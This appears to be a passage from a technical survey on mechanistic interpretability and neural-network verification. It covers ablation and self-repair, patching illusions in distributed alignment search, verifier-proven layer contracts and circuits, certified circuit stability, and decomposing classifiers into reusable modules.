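The residual stream carries the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Suppose an activation is h = Fa, where the columns of F are the feature directions and the vector a gives the strength of each feature. Cain points out that the matrix FᵀF then contains all the overlaps between these directions. If the directions have length 1, the entry in row i and column j is how much of feature j leaks into a reading of feature i.

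The one-bit example, in which the consumer reads the sign of coordinate 1, shows how leakage affects a contract. Suppose ten other components write to the same packet as Producer A. Each writes a vector of length 1, mostly along coordinate 2 but tilted slightly, so that it also adds +0.15 or −0.15 to coordinate 1. These vectors are nearly perpendicular to the coordinate 1 axis, at about 81 degrees. The table shows what happens when Producer A sends a 1, for all 1,024 combinations of signs. The last column uses the earlier contract, which requires coordinate 1 to be at least 0.5 when the packet carries a 1.

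| Components that add −0.15 | Coordinate 1 | Combinations | Consumer reads | Valid packet for a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 0.7 or more | 848 | 1 | yes |
| 7 | 0.4 | 120 | 1 | no |
| 8 | 0.1 | 45 | 1 | no |
| 9 | −0.2 | 10 | 0 | no |
| 10 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | no |

In the worst case the interference is −1.5 and the consumer gets the bit wrong. If the signs are random and independent, the consumer gets the bit wrong in 11 of the 1,024 combinations (about 1.1%). The packet is invalid much more often, in 176 combinations (17%).

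A contract that covers every case has to rule out this arrangement, even though the arrangement gives the right answer 99% of the time. Accepting it because it fails only 1.1% of the time assumes that the components' signs are independent. If all ten components react to the same thing, such as whether the text is in English, their signs agree, and the bit flips whenever they are all negative. Even with independent signs, the bit flips about 24% of the time if there are 100 components.

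A contract could instead limit what the other components do. Requiring their total contribution to stay between −0.5 and +0.5 would keep the packet valid, but checking this means examining all the components together. A limit of 0.05 on each component is easy to check, but all ten fail it because each can contribute 0.15. Sparsity would help more. If at most three of the ten are active on any input, the total never exceeds 0.45 and every packet is valid. However, the 0.15 is an invented number, and someone would have to measure both the overlaps and the sparsity for each real interface.

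### Components that compensate for each other

Researchers often infer what a component does by ablating it and measuring the damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

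The damage measured by ablating a component is hard to interpret when another component compensates for the loss. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and head B adds 2 points only when A is missing. Ablating A lowers the score by 1, which suggests that A has a minor role, but in a network without B, ablating A lowers the score by 3.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how much Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, compensates when each of its attention heads is ablated, using a million tokens of text. It compares a head's direct contribution to the output scores with the change in those scores when the head's activation is swapped for one from another input. Without compensation, the two would be equal. For many heads in later layers, the change was smaller than the contribution. This was true even in the last layer,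 where only the final normalisation and readout follow the heads, so the compensation there presumably comes from rescaling. The compensation was also incomplete, and ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable change.

The best-studied case is GPT-2 Small on the kind of sentence that Sutter and colleagues used, where the right answer is whichever of two names has appeared only once. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy that name to the end. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ablates all three and attributes 39% of the resulting repair to two negative heads. Negative heads lower the scores of names that earlier heads have promoted, so they lower them less when the name movers are ablated. Backup heads also contribute to the repair, through a different mechanism.

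A bad replacement for head A may pass a test of the whole network because B compensates for it, and then fail in a network without B. Removing A also gives B activations it never received before, so a precondition in B's contract based on recordings from the intact network omits the one situation in which B matters. These measurements date from 2023 and 2024, and there seem to be no comparable ones for recent large models.

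### What to put in place of an activation

Hadad and colleagues review the objections to the usual substitutes for an ablated activation. Zero is arbitrary, and the network may never have received it in training. The mean over many inputs and a value sampled from another input both depend on which inputs the researcher uses. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead leaves an attention head in place but makes it attend equally to all tokens so far, which removes only its ability to choose between them.

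Three invented components show how the verdicts can differ.

| Component's output | What the consumer does with it | Zero | Mean | Sampled from another input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 5 | subtracts 5, should get 0 | −5, wrong | 0, right | 0, right |
| +1 or −1, equally often | squares it, should get 1 | 0, wrong | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| +1 or −1, depending on the bit | takes the sign, should recover the bit | 0, wrong | 0, wrong | right half the time |

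All three components appear essential under zero ablation. The first appears unnecessary under mean ablation, and the first two do under sampling. The results differ because sampling tests whether the consumer needs information about the current input, while zero ablation tests whether it can handle a zero. Only the third consumer needs that information, but none of the three can handle a zero. In the first two rows, a failure under zero ablation is therefore evidence about the consumer's precondition, not about what the producer contributes.

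The mean can also be a value that never occurs. In the last two rows it is 0, halfway between the only two values that the component produces. Sampled values do occur, but a finite sample can miss the ones that cause problems, so Hadad and colleagues try to prove results for all reachable values at once.

### Patching part of an activation

Patching a whole activation is crude when it carries several variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns a direction v, of length 1, and transfers only the part of the activation that lies along it. If a is the activation in the current run and b the one from the other run, the patched activation is

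a + (v·b − v·a)v.

Training selects the direction v whose patches best produce the intended change in the answer. Even if training succeeds, that may not be enough to justify a meaning contract in which v is the direction that carries the variable.

Makelov and colleagues built their toy network to show how this can go wrong. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the network returns 2·2 + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5. But on ordinary inputs only the third hidden value carries x to the output, and the patch left it at 1. Makelov and colleagues call the first value's direction disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second dormant because it would affect the output but is always zero on ordinary inputs. The patch uses the difference in the first value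 to make the second nonzero, which puts the hidden values outside the reachable set.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the two-name task. The variable was which name comes first, and a successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. They trained one direction on the hidden neurons of an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another on the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the model is indifferent on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

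| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The matrix at the end of the MLP layer turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input do not affect its output. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside the layer removes almost half of it. Most of this effect depends on the "disconnected" part of the direction, which does not affect the matrix's output and has no effect when patched alone. The direction in the residual stream does not depend in this way on its disconnected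 part, the part that the three name movers do not use. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their own runs, DAS flipped about 4% of answers in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream, and they take the 4% to mean that DAS correctly found nothing there. They also distrust the measure in the middle column, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a reduction of about 50%, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three patches that each remove half of the preference would reliably flip the answer.

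Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for disconnected parts rejects (0, 0, 1), the direction that actually carries x in the toy network. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector returns 1.8 instead of 5 if the vector keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vector to length 1, and the patch then returns the full 5. However, the misleading direction also returns 5 with rescaling, and without rescaling it returns 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the genuine direction's 1.8. The toy network therefore gives no reason to trust the test, and the case for it depends on the GPT-2 results. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden values turns the misleading direction into the genuine one. In a real model, they argue, such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of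 an MLP layer with the residual stream.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why patching part of an activation can change the output more than patching all of it. The paper proves that, as long as the output responds roughly linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the activation changes by (1, 0) between two runs, and the output increases equally with both coordinates, so its gradient is (1, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between the change and the gradient changes it by 1.207, and patching the perpendicular remainder changes it by −0.207. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along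 the new halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5, which is a two-dimensional version of the toy network's problem.

In six models of up to a billion parameters, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the patch has reproduced what the network does. At the last activation before the output, where the true effect is known exactly, directions trained this way had too large an effect in all fourteen models tested, with medians from 1.64 to 3.00 times the true effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained towards the true effect and changed nothing else, the median error was 3%. Even the direction in GPT-2's residual stream that Makelov and colleagues present as a success has a larger effect than the whole stream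 (140.7% against 123.6%).

An inflated direction has some use, since writing to it changes the answer, but it is a poor description of what the existing producer writes. A new producer built to that description could send the consumer activations that it never received in training.

It is less clear how often this involves a truly dormant pathway. DAS certainly uses such pathways when they exist. In models where Liu and Chen planted pathways that push neurons out of their ordinary ranges, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mostly through them. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the information, about 30% of its remaining successes on subject-verb agreement depended on such neurons. Their check cannot reliably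 detect unusual combinations of ordinary values, so the true shares may be higher.

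## Proofs about layers and circuits

Recordings and patches cover only the inputs that a researcher tries. A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove a claim about every input in a region. Most verification and the specification languages that support it concern whole models. Verifiers can also check a condition on a hidden layer, and more recently researchers have applied them to circuits.

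### What a verifier takes and returns

A verifier takes a network, a condition on its input and a condition that describes a bad output. In Hadad and colleagues' definition, the answer is "no" if some input that meets the first condition produces a bad output, and "yes" otherwise. To prove a Hoare triple about a network, the user supplies the precondition as the input condition and the negation of the postcondition as the bad-output condition.

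Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons:

a1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), a2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

b1 = ReLU(0.5·a1 − 0.2·a2), b2 = ReLU(−0.5·a1 + 0.1·a2)

The network chooses class 1 if b1 is larger than b2, and class 2 if b2 is larger. Suppose we want to prove that it always chooses class 1 when x1 is between 1 and 2 and x2 is between −2 and −1. The simplest kind of verifier passes ranges through the layers. Here a1 is between 2 and 4 and a2 is between 0 and 1, so b1 is at least 0.5·2 − 0.2·1 = 0.8. The input to b2 is at most −0.5·2 + 0.1·1 = −0.9, so b2 is zero. This proves that b1 is larger than b2 at every point in the square, so the network always chooses class 1 there.

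Now let x1 range from 1 to 4 and x2 from −4 to 0. The claim is still true, and the number entering b1 never falls below 0.3, but the method can't prove it. It combines the smallest a1, which is 1 (at x1 = 1), with the largest a2, which is 4 (at x1 = 4), although these come from different inputs. The resulting lower bound is −0.3, so the method can't rule out that b1 is zero. A verifier that uses only ranges has to return "unknown" here.

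Exact methods rely on a ReLU network being linear once each neuron is fixed as on (positive) or off (zero). Each such case is easy to solve, but n neurons can give up to 2^n cases, and the general problem is NP-hard. Modern verifiers therefore compute ranges or similar bounds first and split neurons into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive. According to Hadad and colleagues, the leading tools handle image networks with millions of parameters this way, but transformers remain a major challenge.

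### On/off patterns as preconditions

Gopinath and colleagues wanted contracts for networks whose developers had not written any. They start from a desired output, such as "the network chooses class 1", and search for a precondition that guarantees it. Each precondition is a pattern that requires some neurons to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest unconstrained. A pattern within one hidden layer is a layer property, which is a region contract in the terms used earlier.

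In the small network, "b1 on, b2 off" guarantees class 1. So does "a1 on, a2 off" in the previous layer, but that pattern covers fewer inputs. The inputs (1, 0), from class 1, and (4, 3), from class 2, each turn on both a1 and a2, but the later layer separates them.

Gopinath and colleagues look for minimal patterns, in which every condition is necessary. By that standard "b2 off" is redundant, because b2 is zero whenever an input turns b1 on. But this depends on the earlier layers. Another producer might send the packet (1, 5), which has b1 on and gives class 2, so a contract that allows new producers needs to include "b2 off".

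One method for finding patterns in larger networks records which neurons in a layer are on for many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these records. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern, which a verifier can prove or refute. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method adds more neurons to the pattern and tries again.

The main test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses 45 networks. Gopinath and colleagues studied one of these networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The network takes distances, angles and speeds as input and outputs one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One pattern in layer 5 covered 109,417 of the 384,221 recorded inputs, and the team proved that a strengthened version of this pattern guarantees "clear of conflict".

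They then used this kind of pattern to split a proof in two. If A is a condition on the input, σ a pattern in layer 5 and B the desired output, then

A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B together give A ⇒ B.

This is Hoare's chaining rule, with σ as the postcondition of the first five layers and the precondition of the rest. For one safety property, the first half of the proof took 2 minutes and the second took 5, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof. The second half succeeded only after the state of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons was fixed, so the contract sped up the proof but is hardly a readable description of what layer 5 passes on. For two harder properties, no single pattern covered all the relevant inputs, and the proof had to be split into many cases.

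Some of the same researchers later derived the contract from the system around the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an autonomous system without its perception network and computes the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. Any network that satisfies this assumption can replace the original. This is close to the replaceability that Bagheri wants, but it applies to a whole network in a conventional system, where the outputs already have a meaning.

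### Ranges that a monitor checks

Even the precondition is hard to write for a network that reads camera images. An engineer may want to prove that the car never steers far left when the road bends right, but nobody can express "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues faced this problem with an Audi network that suggests a car's next waypoint and orientation (*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, 2019).

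They trained a small classifier to recognise a right bend from the activations in a late layer. The verifier then had to analyse only the classifier and the layers after that one. It searched for an activation that the classifier labels "right bend" and that the remaining layers turn into "far left". Omitting the earlier layers made the problem small enough to solve, but it was then unclear which activations to consider.

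Allowing every possible activation is safe but much too broad. Calculating bounds from the earlier layers is also safe, but the bounds cover activations from inputs, such as random noise, that a car's camera would never produce. Cheng and colleagues instead used the range of each neuron on the training images. If a neuron had only taken values from −0.1 to 0.6, they assumed in the proof that it always would. A monitor in the car checks this assumption while the network runs and warns when a value falls outside the range, which means that the precondition has failed and the proof no longer applies.

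Ranges for single neurons often proved too coarse, so the difference between neighbouring neurons was sometimes recorded too. Suppose two neurons each vary from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, the separate ranges allow results from −1 to 1, while the recorded difference allows only −0.1 to 0.1. Comparing only neighbours can still miss important relationships. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, where the hidden values are (x, 0, x), the first and third values must match, but they aren't neighbours, so this method would accept the impossible activation (1, 0, −1).

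With this method they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend, as long as the monitor raises no alarm. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight, and suspected a flaw in the network. They also could not train a useful classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes, perhaps because the late layers had discarded that information.

Even a successful proof does not cover right bends that the classifier misses, so Cheng and colleagues give only a statistical guarantee when the classifier misses some. The training images came from one segment of a German motorway, so the monitor may warn often elsewhere. A later tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, reviews many kinds of monitor and stresses that rigorous design depends partly on data from outside the intended operating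 conditions.

### Patterns that cover unseen images

To specify how an image classifier should behave, developers usually take an image with a known label and ask a verifier to prove that the answer stays the same when every pixel changes by up to some radius ε. The images within this radius form a ball around the original. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2023) points out that such balls are too small to cover new images. In one example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a test image of a 1 was 0.53 away from the closest training image, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. But changing that training image by 0.2 could make the network classify it as an 8. Any ball around the training image large enough to include the test image would therefore also include images that the network gets wrong.

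Geng and colleagues instead mine an on/off pattern for each digit from the training images. With a threshold of 0.99, the pattern for 7 requires a neuron to be on if at least 99% of the 7s turn it on, and off if at most 1% do. A verifier can then check that every input that follows the pattern gets the answer 7, and that no input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. Summing Geng and colleagues' counts over all ten digits shows how the threshold affects coverage of the 10,000 test images.

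| Threshold | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Lower thresholds put more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images follow it, but those that do are more likely to belong to its class. Geng and colleagues report that a verified pattern covers up to 84% of the test images, whereas balls around the training images cover none. They also proved robustness for balls ten times larger on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by requiring inputs to follow the pattern as well as lie in the ball. Part of this gain comes from excluding problematic inputs, so anyone who relies on such a proof has to check each new input against the pattern, just as Cheng and colleagues' monitor checks inputs against its ranges.

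Proving a pattern establishes only what the network will output, so even a proven pattern is not a meaning contract. Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows the verified pattern for 1 but is labeled 7. They present it as an example of imperfect data, and the label may be wrong, but the proof does not show whether it is.

These patterns contained many neurons that the proofs did not need. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) searches for the smallest pattern that still guarantees the answer. Its patterns use a much smaller fraction of the neurons, so they cover more inputs, and they extend the provable bounds by up to several orders of magnitude.

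### Circuits that provably agree with the network

An on/off pattern describes what a layer may receive, but not which components produce the network's output. Hadad and colleagues use verifiers to study those components. Their contract requires a circuit to reproduce the full network's output to within a tolerance δ, and they define two versions of it.

- An **input-robust** circuit agrees with the full network on every input in small balls around some chosen images, while the components outside the circuit stay fixed at constant values such as zero.
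- A **patching-robust** circuit agrees with the full network on the chosen images themselves, whatever activations the components outside the circuit receive from inputs in the balls.

The first definition varies the input and the second varies the surroundings. In symbols, let f_G be the full network, f_C the circuit, and α the activations of everything outside it. Input robustness requires

‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the balls, with α fixed,

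and patching robustness requires

‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for each chosen image x and every α that some z in the balls produces.

Verifiers accept one network at a time, but these conditions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit and the full network into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input. With ten digits, the joined network has 20 outputs, and the verifier searches for an input on which the two scores for the correct digit differ by more than δ.

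For patching robustness, the circuit half receives the chosen image and the full-network half receives a nearby image. The full network's activations replace those of the components missing from the circuit. The verifier therefore checks only activations that the network can produce, which avoids the objections to zero and mean ablation. Hadad and colleagues add a third branch to prove both kinds of robustness at once.

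### Several circuits that meet one specification

The full network always agrees with itself, so a useful circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, from weakest to strongest:

- **Quasi-minimal:** removing at least one particular component breaks the contract.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component breaks it.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components breaks it.
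- **Cardinally minimal:** no circuit with fewer components meets the contract.

They illustrate the grades with a network of six nodes and two input bits. The operation XOR (⊕) returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, so XORing anything with itself gives 0. The nodes compute

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0,

and the output is the XOR of all six. The two copies of x1 cancel, as do v4 and v5, and v6 contributes nothing, so the network returns x2. The contract for a circuit is that the XOR of its own nodes must also equal x2 for all four inputs.

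Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 meet this contract. If one of these circuits includes v1, it has both nodes or neither node of each matching pair. Otherwise, it has exactly one node from each pair. Node v6 can be present or absent.

| Circuits that return x2 | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Cardinally minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {v1} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {v2, v4}, {v2, v5}, {v3, v4}, {v3, v5} | yes | yes | yes | no |
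| {v1, v2, v3}, {v1, v4, v5}, {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} | yes | yes | no | no |
| Any of these eight circuits with v6 added | yes | no | no | no |

Hadad and colleagues present the five-node circuit as only quasi-minimal. But by their definition it is also locally minimal, because removing any one node changes the result to 0, x1 or x1 ⊕ x2.

The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} share no nodes, yet both meet the contract and neither contains a smaller circuit that does. So a proof that a circuit meets its specification does not show that the circuit is *the* mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits present the same problem in real language models. This problem matters most to someone deciding which nodes to inspect or edit.

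The basic search algorithm is greedy. It starts with the full network, considers each component in turn, and removes it if the remaining circuit still meets the contract. On the six-node network, it can only remove v6, because removing any other node by itself breaks the contract. It therefore returns five nodes regardless of the order in which it considers them, although v1 alone would be enough.

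A single pass needs one check per component. Repeating the pass until nothing changes guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components. A binary search needs a logarithmic number of checks but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

The greedy algorithm always returns a subset-minimal circuit if the contract is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. This is because if removing a component breaks a monotonic contract, removing more components cannot repair it. The XOR contract is not monotonic, since {v1} is valid but {v1, v2} is not.

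Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of robustness at once makes the contract monotonic under two conditions. First, the balls for the patches must contain the balls for the inputs, which is easy to arrange. Second, any activations that different components take on different inputs must also be able to occur together. Grant and colleagues' result implies that this second condition fails for almost any shape the activations fill. The guarantee of subset-minimality is therefore doubtful for an ordinary trained network unless someone checks that the second condition holds.

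One way to find the smallest valid circuit is to look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every valid circuit must include at least one. Suppose that removing a breaks the contract, and so does removing b and c together. Every valid circuit must then contain a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two components. In general, the smallest set that includes something from every blocking set is the smallest valid circuit, and using only some of the blocking sets gives a lower bound on its size. Both results again require a monotonic contract. In experiments with single digits, some of the greedy circuits matched the lower bound.

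### Circuit sizes, run times and certified rates

The main experiments used four image networks. The components were single neurons in a digit classifier and convolutional filters (small learned pattern detectors) in the other three. Each circuit had to work for only three images, usually of the same class. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same greedy search but tested the contract only on those images, then used a verifier to check whether the resulting circuit was also input-robust.

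| Network | Components | Ball radius | Size when checked on images | Share the verifier certified | Size when proven | Time for proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Small photographs | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Airport runways | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

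The searches without proofs took less than a third of a second on average. (The paper counts 31 neurons in the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

Most circuits that worked on the three images failed somewhere in the tiny balls around them. This is the most useful result, because it shows that agreement on a few examples is weak evidence of robustness. The proven circuits were all robust by construction, since the algorithm removes a component only after the verifier confirms that the smaller circuit still meets the contract. They needed only between one and three or four extra components. That number grew quickly with the radius, however, and a circuit that keeps almost every component explains little. The proven digit circuit kept 28.8 of the 34 neurons at a radius of 0.05, and the proven runway circuit kept 7.9 of the 8 filters at 0.01.

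For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared the proven circuits with circuits found by replacing missing components with zeros or averages.

| Network | Ball radius | Zero: size and certified share | Mean: size and certified share | Size when proven | Time for proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 min |
| Small photographs | 0.03 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 min |
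| Traffic signs | 0.005 | 32.7, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 min |
| Airport runways | 0.01 | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 min |

For digits, the proven circuits were smaller than the others. Zero can be further from the network's usual activations than the activations of a nearby image are, so zero ablation may force the search to keep components that the proof can drop.

The certified shares leave out cases in which the verifier ran out of time. These were at most 5% of cases in the first table, but 12% for digits and 31% for photographs in the second. The true share for zero ablation on photographs could be anywhere from 32% to 63%, depending on how those cases would have turned out.

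The contract is also weaker than "agreement" suggests, because in the classifiers it covers only the score of the correct class. In the first table, that score could move by 2 points for digits and photographs and by 5 for traffic signs. A certified circuit may therefore give a different answer from the full network if another class's score rises. For digits, Hadad and colleagues also tried a condition on the answer, which required the correct digit to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, however far its own score moved. This condition was easier to meet. Circuits checked only on the images needed an average of 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.6 under the score condition, and the verifier certified 73% of them, compared with 19.2%. Proven circuits needed 12.0 neurons, compared with 15.8.

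### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

The result of every circuit search depends on the examples used, so a different set of crocodile photographs may produce a different crocodile circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee against this instability. The guarantee concerns the search itself and works with any search algorithm.

Their method deletes each example in the dataset with probability p, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as in the circuit if more than a share τ of the runs include it, and as out if more than a share τ exclude it. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

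The guarantee covers up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With probability p^r, the random deletions remove all r changed examples, and the run is the same as without the changes. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. A component that starts above τ keeps a majority if τ − (1 − p^r) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula. For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One change can lower the share from 95% to 55%, but two could lower it to 31%, so r = 1.

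The theorem in the paper is stronger than this argument supports. It states that rerunning the method on the changed dataset gives the same decision for every certified component, but the formula guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same. Suppose a search includes a component unless one particular photograph is present. The component gets all the votes without that photograph, but only 60% once it is added, because the deletions remove it in 60% of runs. The component still has a majority but falls short of 95%, so the method now abstains.

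The experiments used networks much larger than a verifier could handle, including the image classifier ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small. On ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues found circuits for 100 kinds of object and measured how often each circuit recognised its own kind. Certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with about 34% of the components, while ordinary ones reached 83% with 70%. On three language tasks, including the two-name task, certified and ordinary circuits both reached 100% accuracy on familiar prompts, but the certified ones needed 38 to 75% fewer edges. Saving and reusing intermediate results kept the run time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

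The accuracy on images is hard to interpret. The full network scores only 78% on the same photographs. On a deliberately difficult set, the certified circuits score 94% and the full network scores 7%. Each circuit is tested only on its own kind of object, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Removing the components that recognise other animals makes a circuit more likely to do this. The high scores may therefore partly reflect a bias towards one answer.

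Examples of individual neurons give some support to the claim that certification removes irrelevant components. In the circuit for digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces, while many of the neurons on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. But stability and faithfulness are different properties. A search that always returned the same randomly chosen neurons, whatever the dataset, would be perfectly stable. In the XOR example, the greedy algorithm returns the same five nodes every time, though four of them are unnecessary.

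Anani and colleagues can certify stability under as many as 59 changes, but only with larger datasets. By their formula, certifying 59 changes requires deleting more than 98.8% of the examples in each run, so the search must still work with less than 1.2% of them.

### How far the proofs reach

| Work | Largest network | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gopinath and colleagues | 6 layers of 50 neurons | every input in a stated region |
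| Cheng and colleagues | last layers of an Audi camera network | images that keep activations within recorded ranges |
| Geng and colleagues | 6 layers of 256 neurons for digits | every input that follows a pattern |
| Hadad and colleagues | 72 filters; about 273,000 parameters in the traffic-sign network | small balls around three images |
| Anani and colleagues | ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small | a few changes to the dataset, with 99.9% confidence |

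Only the last row includes a language model, and its guarantee does not concern what the circuit computes. The other rows involve networks that are tiny by current standards. Faster verifiers would help with larger networks, but they would not help researchers choose what to prove.

A proof over small balls covers almost no realistic inputs. In Geng and colleagues' example, the closest training image was 0.53 away from the test image, more than 50 times the radius that Hadad and colleagues used for digits. A circuit that agrees with the network throughout a ball of radius 0.01 around three 7s may still disagree with it on another handwritten 7.

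Patching robustness has a related limit. The activations that replace the missing components come from almost identical images, so the proof shows only that the circuit tolerates small variations in the rest of the network. At a radius of zero, the replacements would be the original activations, and even an empty circuit would pass. Hadad and colleagues' digit circuits shrink with the radius, from 23.2 neurons at 0.05 to 11.3 at 0.005. A small patching-robust circuit may therefore depend heavily on the components outside it staying close to their original activations.

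Reuse requires more than this, because Bagheri's strong conformance also covers packets from producers that do not exist yet. Gopinath and colleagues' split proof comes closest, because its second half starts from a condition on a hidden layer. But that condition came from one network's activations and held for one set of coordinates, and nobody used it to connect a layer from another network.

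## Experiments that cut trained classifiers into reusable modules

Software engineers have tried to reuse parts of networks without proofs. They start with a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and extract one module per class. For example, the module for cats scores how much an image looks like a cat. Developers could then build a new classifier from existing modules, or replace a faulty module without retraining the rest.

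### How to cut out a module

Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, used a method with four steps. To extract a cat module from a network with ReLU units:

1. Run the training images of cats through the network and remove every unit that stays at zero on all of them.
2. Run some images of the other classes and restore units that they activate. Without this step, the module would call almost anything a cat. With 200 classes, 1,000 cats would need about five images from each of the other 199 classes.
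3. Reduce the output layer to two outputs. "Cat" keeps its old weights, and "not cat" gets the average of the weights of all the other classes.
4. Work backwards from the output and remove units that contribute only to "not cat".

To combine modules, run them all on the same image and choose the class whose module is most confident.

Convolutional layers are harder to cut into modules because they apply the same weights at every position in the image. Removing a weight would remove it everywhere, so Pan and Rajan keep the weights and store a list of the positions that are inactive for each class.

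### Results for finished networks

Pan and Rajan tested convolutional networks of three depths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on a 200-class version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Splitting a network into modules and recombining all of them lowered accuracy by 1.77 percentage points on average.

The overlap measure is the Jaccard index, the number of elements two sets share divided by the number in their union. Since a module is mostly a subset of its network, the index is roughly the share of the network that the module keeps. It averaged 0.63. Accuracy fell more with smaller modules, by an average of 4.1 points for the three networks whose modules had an index of 0.41 to 0.52 and 0.6 points for the other six. The ImageNet figures are odd because step 4 should only remove units, which would lower the index, but the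 average rose from 0.35 to 0.73.

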